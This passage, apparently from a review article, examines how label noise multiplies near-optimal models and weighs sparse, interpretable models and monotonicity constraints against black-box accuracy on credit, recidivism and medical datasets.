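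To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers kept the class fixed at sparse trees of depth four and added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets. At each noise level, they made 25 noisy copies and used TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every sparse tree within the tolerance. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise, as expected from the shrinking gaps. Before they added noise, hard-to-predict datasets, such as the COMPAS recidivism data, also had more good trees than easy ones.

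A constraint on predictions needs good models that differ from one another as well as a large number of them. The paper measures this with pattern diversity. A pattern is the full list of a model's predictions on the dataset, and pattern diversity is the average share of cases on which two patterns from the Rashomon set disagree. If a share aᵢ of the patterns is right about case i, it equals

(2/n) × the sum of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) over all n cases

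At a tolerance of two points, the four good classifiers in our example agree on the outer rows and split evenly on the middle ones, so the diversity is 25%. The researchers prove that an upper bound on diversity rises with label noise, but the bound can be loose (it is 50% in our example), and they don't prove a lower bound. In the experiment, diversity rose on most of the 12 datasets but stayed about the same on two, the FICO credit data and a dataset about bar coupons. The researchers suggest these two were already very noisy.

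A larger set of good models can also be less diverse. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks on tabular and image data, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often gave fewer good networks than changing the order of the training cases, but the good networks it gave disagreed more with each other. Although the experiment varied randomness in training rather than in the outcomes, it shows why a long list of good models may offer little choice to someone looking for a fair one.

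### Estimating how simple a model can be

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, asked how much simplification a given amount of noise allows. They consider methods that minimise the loss plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity R(f), such as each leaf of a tree. On noisy labels the method minimises

(1 − 2ρ)L(f) + ρ + λR(f)

If we drop the constant ρ and divide by 1 − 2ρ, we see that the same model minimises L(f) + (λ/(1 − 2ρ))R(f) on the clean labels. Flipping labels at random therefore has the same effect, on average, as increasing the penalty on complexity.

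We can turn this into a limit on the size of the best tree before fitting one. The best tree must have a penalised loss no higher than that of a constant prediction, which is a tree with one leaf. Suppose that on clean labels the constant errs on 50% of cases, no tree errs on fewer than 30%, and each leaf costs one percentage point:

| Flip rate ρ | Equivalent penalty per leaf on clean labels | Most leaves the best tree can have |
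|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 21 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 points | 17 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 points | 13 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 points | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5 points | 5 |

The smaller tree is not always as accurate. Boner and colleagues prove that the best penalised model under noise either has the same complexity and clean-label loss as the best one without noise, or is simpler and has a higher clean-label loss. If the noise is only in the recording, the clean labels are the true outcomes, so the simpler model predicts those outcomes less well.

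They tested the equivalence on four recidivism and four credit datasets, with flip rates of up to 30%. To approximate the average over all possible flips, they pooled 250 noisy copies of each dataset before fitting a tree. As noise increased, the number of leaves fell and followed the number predicted by the heavier penalty, while accuracy on clean test data barely changed. These trees were small to begin with. In the slides by Boner and colleagues, trees with 4 to 10 leaves match the accuracy of black-box models on all eight datasets.

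The trees in the Rashomon sets also became simpler as noise increased, with fewer leaves on average. Boner and colleagues prove that, if noise pushes the clean data's best model far enough from the top, every model that newly enters the set is simpler than that model. They infer that fair or monotone models should also be easier to find on noisy data. But a simple model can still be unfair, and the theorem does not show that any of the new models is fair or monotone.

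This argument depends on the penalty, because without it the flips don't change the expected ranking of models. For unpenalised trees, Boner and colleagues look at single features instead. They score each feature by its AUC, the probability that a random positive case has a higher value of the feature than a random negative case. If 20% of the outcomes in a large balanced dataset are flipped, a feature with an AUC of 0.90 drops to about 0.74 and one with 0.60 drops to about 0.56. Because the gap between features narrows, more of them count as nearly as good as the best one, and more trees use at least one of them. These trees usually include most of the Rashomon set, although a tree can use a good feature and still predict badly.

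All these results assume that the flip rate is known and is the same for every case. Boner and colleagues caution that a real dataset contains only one draw of the noise, so on a small sample the best tree may differ from the one that is best on average over many draws.

### Outcomes without noise

When the features determine the outcome completely, η(x) is always 0 or 1, and every disagreement with the best classifier, f\*, is an error. A model's excess loss is then the share of cases on which it disagrees with f\*. If the class also contains the true rule, the accuracy lost to a constraint equals the distance from the best model to the nearest model that satisfies the constraint. In the previous section, this distance was only an upper limit on the loss.

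We can see this by replacing the labels in the sixteen-classifier example. In the second row of the table below, the outcome is positive exactly when b = 1. In the third, it is positive when exactly one of a and b equals 1.

| Outcome | Classifiers within 2 points of the best | Accuracy lost to a one-feature limit | Accuracy lost to monotonicity | Accuracy lost to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original noisy labels | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 points |
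| Equal to b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 points |
| Exactly one of a and b | 1 | 50 points | 25 points | 0 |

When only one good model exists, a constraint can be met without losing accuracy only if that model satisfies it. When the outcome equals b, the classifier "b" makes no errors and every other classifier makes at least 25. All six classifiers that satisfy parity make 50 errors, an extreme case of the conflict between parity and accuracy that arises when base rates differ. Under the third rule, parity doesn't reduce accuracy, because the one good classifier happens to select half of each group, but that classifier is neither monotone nor limited to one feature.

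If we flip the labels of the second dataset at a rate of 40%, the measured loss of accuracy from parity falls from 50 points to 10. If the flips are recording errors, parity still lowers accuracy on the true outcomes by 50 points.

Noise does not guarantee that a simple model will do well either. The previous section described a rule that predicts "yes" when an odd number of ten features are "yes". With 20% of labels flipped, that rule errs on 20% of cases, but a tree of depth nine or less still errs on 50%. Requiring a shallow tree therefore loses 30 points of accuracy, down from 50 without noise but still a large loss. An analyst with little data might never find the rule and might conclude that no method beats a simple one.

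Rudin explains where complex models help by distinguishing noisy problems from noise-free ones. Image recognition is noise-free in the sense that an image of a chair always contains a chair, and very large neural networks dominate it. On many noisy problems, they have brought little improvement. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from typed trouble tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s, boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could also read the logistic regression model and point out problems in the data.

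Imitating an existing model is also a noise-free problem, even when the original data were noisy, because the labels are that model's predictions. Rudin and colleagues give this as the reason simple explanations of a complex model generally have to sacrifice accuracy. Suppose a bank already uses "a or b" on the original noisy data and wants a one-feature version. The classifier "b" disagrees with "a or b" on 25 of the 100 cases, so it is a poor copy, but it makes only 34 errors in predicting the real outcomes, while the bank's model makes 35. An analyst who wants a simple model should therefore fit it to the outcomes, not to the predictions of the model it will replace.

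There can also be many good models without noise if the classes lie far apart. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which almost any learning method does well. Suppose one feature is below 0.3 for every negative case and above 0.7 for every positive case. Every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 then separates the classes perfectly, so 40% of the thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally good. An analyst can choose a convenient one, such as 0.5, but the choice does not help with parity, because all of these thresholds give the same predictions for every case in the data and so leave each group's selection rate unchanged.

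## Sparsity: small models against the most accurate ones

Loan default and reoffending are both noisy outcomes, so small models should predict them about as well as large ones. Tests on both kinds of data mostly support this, but the accuracy lost depends on how small the model has to be and how well the analyst searches for it.

### The FICO credit data

In 2018, FICO ran a public competition with a dataset of about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines. The label is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and about half did. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no interpretable model would be accurate on these data, so they asked entrants to explain black-box models. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that used an interpretable model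 instead and won an award from FICO.

Their two-layer additive risk model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Within each group, it adds up points for conditions such as "external risk estimate below 64" and converts the total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum, which it converts into a final probability.

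Chen and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested each method on each part after training it on the other nine. They gave most methods the features in two forms, as raw numbers and as yes/no conditions like the one above. The accuracies that Rudin and colleagues later quoted for seven types of model all come from the yes/no version.

| Model | Accuracy, yes/no features | Accuracy, raw features |
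|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost (a widely used form of boosted trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 69.4% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| CART | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

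Chen and colleagues evaluated every method on the same ten test sets, so they could compare the methods set by set, which can detect smaller differences than comparing averages. On the yes/no features, their model did significantly better than CART, the random forest, boosted trees and some of the neural networks.

However, the additive model is not sparse. It uses all 23 features, most with several thresholds. Rudin and colleagues report two much smaller models for the same data. One is a decision tree with seven leaves, which a search algorithm found in 8.1 seconds. It is about 72% accurate on both training and test data. The other is an additive model with 11 features, which took 3.15 seconds to find and is 72.3% accurate on test data.

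Both small models are therefore between one and two points less accurate than the best model in the table, and about one point less than XGBoost. A limit of seven leaves is feasible on these data if the tolerance is two points. Neither small model qualifies if the tolerance is one point, but the test results vary too much between splits for us to be sure of a difference this small.

### What greedy tree-building gets wrong

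For decades, most analysts who wanted a small tree used a greedy method such as CART. CART picks the question that best separates positive from negative cases, splits the data on the answer, and repeats this within each part. It never revises an earlier question. This is fast, but it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

The rule "exactly one of a and b equals 1" from the previous section is an example. A tree with four leaves predicts it without error, but a greedy method may not find that tree. Half the cases are positive whether a is 0 or 1, and the same is true of b, so splitting on either one alone doesn't help. A greedy method that stops when no split helps will predict the same label for every case and be wrong half the time. If it has to split anyway, and the data also contain irrelevant features, it may well split on one of those first.

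Greedy methods also work badly if they choose questions by error rate. Suppose 30 of 100 cases are positive, and a question splits them into two groups of 50, one with 10 positives and the other with 20. "No" is still the better prediction in both groups, so the number of errors stays at 30, even though the split may be a useful first step. Greedy methods therefore use a substitute such as Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from a group have different labels. It falls from 0.42 to an average of 0.40, so the split counts as progress.

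A method that compares whole trees can minimise errors directly, without a substitute such as Gini impurity. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) tested such a method on 109 datasets with yes/no labels. The trees were significantly more accurate on test data when the method minimised errors than when it minimised Gini impurity.

They also compared optimal trees with CART. At depth limits of three, four and five, the optimal trees were more accurate by an average of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees were better because some had limited CART's depth and others had not.

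On average, then, greedy search makes small trees one or two points less accurate than they could be. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the gap reached 10 points on some datasets.

These results also bear on Rudin's objection to Breiman, who used CART trees as evidence that simple models are less accurate than random forests. If CART is free to grow large trees, its main weakness is their size. A better search would therefore be more likely to produce a smaller tree of similar accuracy than a more accurate one, and it probably would not close most of the nine-point gap Breiman found on letter recognition.

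Rudin and colleagues also mention that CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples. This seems to be stronger evidence against CART, but the loss that defines the set penalizes each leaf, so an accurate tree can fall outside the set because it is too large.

### Searching for the best small tree

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, an algorithm that finds the tree with the lowest penalised loss on the training data, which is the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. There are far too many trees to check one by one, so the algorithm rules out large groups of them together. Suppose λ is one percentage point and the best tree so far has four leaves and a 26% error rate, for a total of 30 points. The algorithm then reaches a partly built tree with six leaves, whose finished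 leaves already misclassify 25% of all training cases. Further splits elsewhere can't undo those errors or reduce the number of leaves, so every tree grown from this one will total at least 31 points, and the algorithm can discard them all without building them.

GOSDT also saves time by reusing results. Different sequences of questions often lead to the same group of cases, and the best way to divide that group doesn't depend on which sequence led to it.

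When the search finishes, it has proved that no tree in the class has a lower total on the training data. If the best small tree is still inaccurate, the analyst knows the size limit is responsible and not a poor search. But the proof covers only the thresholds the search was allowed to use. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which a common shortcut for reducing the number of thresholds lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

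*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares two decision trees for Monk 2, a standard test problem. The CART tree has 16 leaves, while the optimised GOSDT tree has nine. At that time, the best methods for optimising trees could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features in about ten minutes, which ruled out many practical problems.

Two later changes made the search much faster. In the first, described in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), GOSDT starts by fitting boosted trees, a black-box model, and uses them to guess, for example, which thresholds are worth considering. On the FICO and COMPAS data, this version matched the test accuracy of a commercial program for optimal trees and was generally faster. Rudin and colleagues used this approach to find their seven-leaf tree.

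The second change, by Babbar and colleagues, is to search thoroughly only near the top of the tree. Each extra level greatly increases the number of possible trees, so most of the computation comes from the lowest levels. Their algorithm, SPLIT, tries all combinations of questions down to a chosen depth and completes each candidate greedily. It can then replace the greedy lower parts of the best candidate with optimal ones. They report that SPLIT is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss of performance. This suggests that greedy choices reduce performance mostly near the top, where each one affects many cases.

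### Rule lists and scoring systems for reoffending

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used a similar search to find the best rule list, a series of if-then statements checked in order. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, the search found an even smaller model, a list of three rules. The list predicts that a person will reoffend within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. It predicts that everyone else will not.

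Rule lists found in this way were 66.5% accurate on test data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. This is good evidence that courts gained no accuracy from the secret formula, but weaker evidence that small models lose no accuracy, because COMPAS may not be the most accurate model possible. Angelino and colleagues also report a more demanding comparison, in which their lists were as accurate as random forests.

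Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, studied 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994. They used the SLIM method to build scoring systems with at most eight non-zero coefficients, each a whole number from −10 to 10. They compared SLIM with eight other methods at predicting arrests for six types of crime within three years of release. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how often the model ranks a person who was arrested above one who was not. Random guessing scores 0.50.

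| Arrest for | Best other method | SLIM scoring system | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Drug offence | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

On five of the six outcomes, the scoring system came within two points of the best method. CART did much worse, so an analyst who tried only CART might have concluded that small models cannot predict violent crime. Zeng and colleagues suspect that CART's greedy search caused its poor performance. SLIM needed far more computing time, up to four hours for each optimisation problem.

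Fatal violence is the exception, with an eight-point gap in AUC. Only 0.7% of the prisoners were arrested for it, about 80 cases in the test set, so each AUC is uncertain by about three points. The gap is probably real, but its size is unclear.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, used newer data, with 1,956 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They conclude that interpretable models can predict reoffending as well as black boxes can. Their Kentucky results for any new offence within two years show that this depends on which interpretable model one uses:

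| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.753 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.751 |
| Additive model with 28 yes/no conditions | 0.748 |
| CART, limited depth | 0.746 |
| Arnold Public Safety Assessment, seven factors | 0.711 |
| RiskSLIM scoring system, three conditions | 0.708 |

The explainable boosting machine comes closest to XGBoost. It fits a separate curve for each feature, and for some pairs of features, so a person can inspect each part. But it generally uses most of the features, so it is not sparse. The additive model with 28 conditions is smaller. It uses 14 original features and is 1.1 points behind XGBoost.

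RiskSLIM, a relative of SLIM that outputs probabilities, loses 5.1 points of AUC. Its scoring system gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and a third for at least five, so it uses a single feature and can distinguish only four levels of risk, from 12% with no points to 73% with three. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, XGBoost ranks about 51 more pairs correctly than RiskSLIM, but only 8 more than the explainable boosting machine.

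The pattern was similar for the other outcomes in Kentucky. RiskSLIM trailed XGBoost by 2.7 to 5.1 points over two years and by 2.8 to 6.9 points over six months. Results usually varied by well under one point between test sets, so these gaps are not due to chance. But RiskSLIM was about as accurate as the Arnold assessment, which several US jurisdictions use to help decide whom to release before trial.

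### The claim that there is no trade-off

Rudin and colleagues conclude from results like these that many domains have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They argue that interpretable models should be the default for high-stakes decisions about people when outcomes are noisy and such models have already been accurate on similar problems.

Their claim is about tabular data with noisy outcomes. They allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, for problems where no one knows a practical way to build an interpretable model, and for tasks where nobody needs an explanation, such as outlining organs in medical images.

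Criminologists had already debated this question. Berk and Bleich argued in 2013 that complex methods predict reoffending substantially better, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden found no real advantage over logistic regression once an analyst had prepared the data well. Zeng and colleagues, who cite both, think the answer depends on how the model will be used. A judge passing sentence needs few false alarms, whereas a screening programme needs to miss few high-risk people, and two models can perform equally well for one purpose but not the other.

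In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view from Rudin and colleagues, writing that users often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. They offer no measurements to support this. The disagreement may be partly about the kind of data, since Guidotti and colleagues also have images, text and time series in mind. Like Rudin and colleagues, they want to replace simple heuristics with more powerful search algorithms.

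On the credit and reoffending data, models that a person can inspect piece by piece usually come within about one or two points of the best black box, and sometimes beat it. Models small enough to memorise can lose much more, as the three-condition score did in Kentucky, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim of "no trade-off". A court might reasonably accept that loss for a score that anyone can check.

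There are also tabular datasets on which methods differ widely. Rudin and colleagues point out that McElfresh and colleagues (2023) had to assemble a special collection of hard datasets because such differences are uncommon. This suggests that methods differ little on a typical dataset, but that doesn't help an analyst whose dataset is one of the hard ones.

### Newer baselines, images and text

The black boxes in the comparisons above are boosted trees, random forests and ordinary neural networks. None is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables that predicts missing labels in a new table from its labeled rows. If such a model is more accurate than boosted trees on a given dataset, sparsity sacrifices more accuracy there than the older comparisons suggest. For example, if a model reached 75% accuracy on the FICO data, the seven-leaf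 tree would be about three points behind it, instead of about two points behind the best black box. Label noise limits how much this gap can grow.

The most accurate methods for images and text rely on structure that a short list of features does not capture, such as the arrangement of pixels or the order of words. Some researchers have instead tried to make neural networks easier to inspect. Prototype networks, for example, classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, though they can be a few percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they are built on.

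OpenAI researchers measured a similar tradeoff in language models in 2025. They trained small models in which most of the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. This made it easier to trace how a model carried out a simple task, but the models became less capable as the share of zeros increased. Larger models offered a better balance between capability and ease of tracing. Even these sparse networks had far more parameters than anyone could check by hand, so they were sparse in a very different sense from a tree with seven leaves.

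### When a small model is likely to be accurate enough

A small model has the best chance of matching a flexible one when data are scarce, because a flexible method needs many cases to learn fine distinctions reliably. In Wang and colleagues' two-year tests, the best interpretable model beat every black box on three of six outcomes in Broward County, which had fewer than 2,000 records. In Kentucky, which had over a hundred times as many, XGBoost came first on all six, though by less than one point each time.

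Good features also help. On the FICO data, changing the raw numbers into yes/no conditions raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.2 points and that of XGBoost by 2.3. Logistic regression on the yes/no features was more accurate than any black box on the raw ones. A model has less to learn when an analyst has already put the important thresholds into the features, or when experts have designed the features, as with counts of prior arrests or missed payments.

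In Zeng and colleagues' study, the scoring system fell furthest behind on fatal violence, the rarest outcome. Complexity alone did not help, since random forests did no better than guessing. Boosted trees and support vector machines did best, and the support vector machines improved by a further 7.7% when the researchers added continuous features. Results for more common crimes may not carry over to an outcome this rare.

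The size limit may matter most. In Kentucky, allowing 28 conditions instead of three recovered about four of the five points that the smallest model lost. An analyst can therefore learn more by fitting models of several sizes than by asking whether "a simple model" is accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues recommend starting with black-box models to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with a modern method for sparse models. If the best tree with seven leaves isn't accurate enough, the best one with ten or fifteen may be, and it may still be small enough to check by hand.

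## Monotonicity: requiring risk to rise or fall with a feature

A model small enough to check by hand can still contain a rule that a lender couldn't defend. For example, a seven-leaf tree might give borrowers with three missed payments a lower risk than borrowers with two, because a few people in the training data recovered after missing three. Lenders have to justify their models to supervisors and rejected applicants, so they often require that predicted risk never fall as missed payments increase. Doctors may want similar guarantees, and researchers have combined monotonicity with fairness constraints to predict reoffending.

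### The cost with unlimited data

For a model that outputs a probability, a common loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. As before, η(x) is the true probability of a positive outcome for a case with features x. The expected squared error of a prediction f(x) is

η(x)(1 − f(x))² + (1 − η(x))f(x)² = (f(x) − η(x))² + η(x)(1 − η(x))

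The last term comes from label noise and is the same for every model, so the best possible model is η itself. The price of monotonicity is therefore

price = lowest average of (f(x) − η(x))² over all monotone models f

This is the squared distance from the true risk function to the nearest monotone one. If the true risk is monotone, the distance is zero and the constraint does not reduce accuracy, provided the hypothesis class is flexible enough to contain η.

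Suppose that 50% of borrowers have no missed payments, 30% have one and 20% have two or more, and that their true risks of default are 5%, 9% and 7%. The nearest non-decreasing model keeps the 5% and gives the other two groups their joint average, 8.2%. When two neighbouring groups make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the population and their risks are out of order by d, averaging them adds

w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) × d²

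to the squared error. Here that is 0.12 × 0.02², or 0.000048. If the two risks were 30% and 10%, the gap would be ten times as large and the cost a hundred times as large, 0.0048. Violations that are small or affect few people therefore cost very little to remove.

If the loss is the error rate, requiring monotonicity can leave accuracy unchanged even when the true risk is not monotone. In both versions of this example, every group's risk is below 50%, so the most accurate yes/no classifier predicts "no default" for everyone, and a constant prediction is monotone.

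### Limits on splits and leaves in boosted trees

A boosted model is a sum of trees. If no tree's output falls as a feature rises, the sum can't fall either, so a boosting library only has to make each tree monotone.

To do so, it first rejects any split on the constrained feature that would put the two sides in the wrong order. Later splits on other features can still undo this order. Suppose a tree splits on missed payments and outputs 0.1 for borrowers with few and 0.3 for borrowers with many. It then splits each side by income, and the best-fitting outputs for low-income borrowers are 0.25 on the "few" side and 0.22 on the "many" side. The output for a low-income borrower would then fall as missed payments increased.

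The usual remedy is to pass limits down the tree. After the first split, the library sets the limit at 0.2, the midpoint of the two outputs. Every later leaf on the "few" side must stay at or below this limit, and every later leaf on the "many" side must stay at or above it. The low-income outputs become 0.2 and 0.22, which are in the right order.

These limits can be stricter than monotonicity requires. If the best-fitting outputs for low-income borrowers were 0.25 and 0.4, they would already be in order, but the limit would still cut the 0.25 to 0.2. A constrained model may therefore lose some accuracy because of how the library imposes the constraint. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) tested alternatives to the method then used by LightGBM, a popular boosting library. On the Adult dataset, the best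 alternative reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by around 0.1% later. Random forests have a similar problem, because forcing them to be monotone introduces bias. The rule-based methods in *Enhanced Random Forest Algorithms for Partially Monotone Ordinal Classification* improved accuracy by reducing this bias.

Constraints can also leave trees too small. To save time, many boosting methods consider only a limited number of thresholds for each feature. According to XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, the constraint may rule out all of them, so the tree does not split at that point. Considering more thresholds reduces this effect.

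### Additive models and the Rashomon set

A boosting library returns one constrained model, so the analyst must also fit an unconstrained one to see how much accuracy was lost. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead search the whole set of good models for a monotone one.

Their models add up one step function per feature, with one height for each range of the feature. A model is monotone increasing in a feature when no step is lower than the one before it.

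If the ranges are fixed, the loss is a convex function of the heights, so any average of two good models is also a good model. This makes the Rashomon set a region with no holes or dents, which Zhong and colleagues approximate with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere, here in many dimensions):

(ω − c)ᵀ Q (ω − c) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of step heights, c is the ellipsoid's centre, and the matrix Q sets its shape. The method makes the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping almost all of it inside the true Rashomon set.

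To find a monotone model, they minimise the left-hand side of this formula while requiring the steps to be in order. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the minimum is at most 1, the ellipsoid contains a monotone model.

For example, suppose that two neighbouring steps have heights 0.5 and 0.3 at the centre, and that the left-hand side is 20(ω₁ − 0.5)² + 5(ω₂ − 0.3)². If the curve is not allowed to fall, the left-hand side is smallest when both heights are 0.46. Its value is then 0.16, which is within the limit, so the ellipsoid contains a monotone model. If the second step had a height of −0.1 at the centre, the minimum would be 1.44, which is over the limit, and no model in the ellipsoid would be monotone. The true Rashomon set might still contain one, because the ellipsoid does not quite fill it.

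Zhong and colleagues tried this on medical data, accepting models whose loss was within 1% of the lowest. In a model that predicts diabetes from 768 women's records, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. They required the curve never to rise and found an acceptable model in 0.04 seconds. They also removed a dip in the curve for body mass index at 40. In both cases the curves for the other features changed only slightly. Finding the ellipsoid takes longer, from about 13 seconds on these data to six and a half minutes on 24,508 intensive-care records, but the analyst only has to do it once to try many constraints.

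The intensive-care records show why such repairs can leave accuracy almost unchanged. The risk curve for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood had a deep, sudden dip at a value of about 330. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 models from the ellipsoid. The curve jumped downwards at that point in 7,012 of them and upwards in some of the others. Only three patients, about 0.012% of the total, had values in that range, so the height of the jump hardly affects the loss. A monotone curve therefore removes the dip with almost no drop in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues attribute jumps like this to an earlier decision to fill in missing values with the average.

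### Falling trees

Monotonicity can also apply to the order of a model's decisions. In a falling rule list, each rule covers people at lower risk than the rule before it, so a doctor who works through the list identifies the highest-risk patients first. However, rule lists can be inaccurate because they have only one path.

*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to trees. When a question leads to a final prediction on one side and more questions on the other, that prediction must be at least as high as every prediction on the other side. When both sides lead to more questions, neither side's predictions limit the other's.

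A falling tree need not be monotone in any feature. For example, a tree might first assign a 40% risk to patients with a temperature below 36°C, then a 30% risk to those above 40°C, and finally a 10% risk to everyone else. The risk falls with each step down the tree, but as temperature increases, it drops from 40% to 10% and then rises to 30%.

The constraint helps the search algorithm, GRAVITree, rule out candidates. Suppose the last final prediction on a path was 30%, and 35% of the cases on one side of a proposed question are positive. However the algorithm divides those cases further, at least one leaf will have a risk of 35% or more, because the average risk across the leaves can't exceed the highest. That leaf would violate the constraint, so the algorithm can discard the question without trying any further divisions.

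Babbar and colleagues compared falling trees with the sparse trees found by TreeFARMS, which are free of this constraint. For each method they averaged the test error over all the trees in the Rashomon set. The average error of the falling trees was higher on 15 of 22 datasets, lower on five and the same on two. Over all 22, it was 0.7 percentage points higher. The results for individual datasets fit the earlier finding that noisy outcomes make good models numerous:

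| Dataset | Error, falling trees | Error, unconstrained sparse trees |
|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| COMPAS reoffending | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Adult | 20.4% | 22.7% |
| Spam | 12.6% | 10.2% |
| Mushrooms | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Falling trees lost almost no accuracy on the credit and reoffending data. On mushrooms, where the features almost determine whether a mushroom is poisonous, their error was more than four times as high. These differences do not isolate the effect of the constraint, because GRAVITree penalises branching while TreeFARMS penalises leaves. This may also explain why falling trees did better on the Adult data. On 16 of the 22 datasets, falling trees needed fewer questions on average to reach a prediction for a positive case.

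In a separate test on intensive-care patients, half of whom died, four falling trees were between 66% and 71% accurate. XGBoost was 73% accurate on the same yes/no features and 78% accurate on the original measurements. Turning measurements into yes/no features therefore caused most of the seven-point gap between the best tree and the best XGBoost model.

### Five credit datasets

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much accuracy models that predict default or bankruptcy lose when they are required to be monotone. It used five public datasets and three boosting libraries. XGBoost and LightGBM restrict splits and leaves in roughly the way described above, while CatBoost uses symmetric trees and adjusts leaf values after each round of boosting.

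For each dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same training and test cases and searching the same grid of settings. Koklev chose each feature's direction from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left a feature unconstrained if its direction was unclear.

Koklev reports each loss as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score. A 2.4% loss from an AUC of 0.90, for instance, would be about 2.2 points. The Brier score is the average squared error, so higher values are worse. The first two results columns in the table are averages over the three libraries. The last column comes from a test on XGBoost alone in which Koklev reversed every constraint.

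| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC lost | Increase in Brier score | AUC lost with reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
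| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

Koklev estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random resamples of each test set and scoring both models on each one. This method can detect small differences because both models are scored on the same cases. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC excluded zero in 10 of the 15 combinations of dataset and library. On German Credit, which had only 300 test cases, all three intervals included zero, and CatBoost's AUC was 0.5% higher with the constraints. The bootstrap does not show how the results would vary with other training data, since each dataset was split only once.

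The loss of AUC depended less on the library than on the dataset. It averaged 0.6% for CatBoost and 0.9% for the other two libraries. Monotonicity barely reduced AUC on the two largest datasets, including Lending Club, even though Koklev trained the Lending Club models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018.

The Polish data are the exception, with all three libraries losing between 2.0% and 2.9% of AUC, though the intervals were wide (0.1% to 4.4% for XGBoost). Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and a measure of accuracy that emphasizes such rare cases fell by 14% to 16%. The Brier score rose by 12.9%, but the absolute increase was small. Predicting a 4.7% risk for every company would give a Brier score of 0.045, so if the unconstrained models did better than that, the constraint added less than 0.006.

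Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of moderate size. The share of constrained features can't be the whole explanation, because the loss on Give Me Some Credit was only 0.2% with nearly the same share (60% against 64%). A small sample is not a convincing explanation either, because restricting a model usually helps when data are scarce, as long as the restriction is true.

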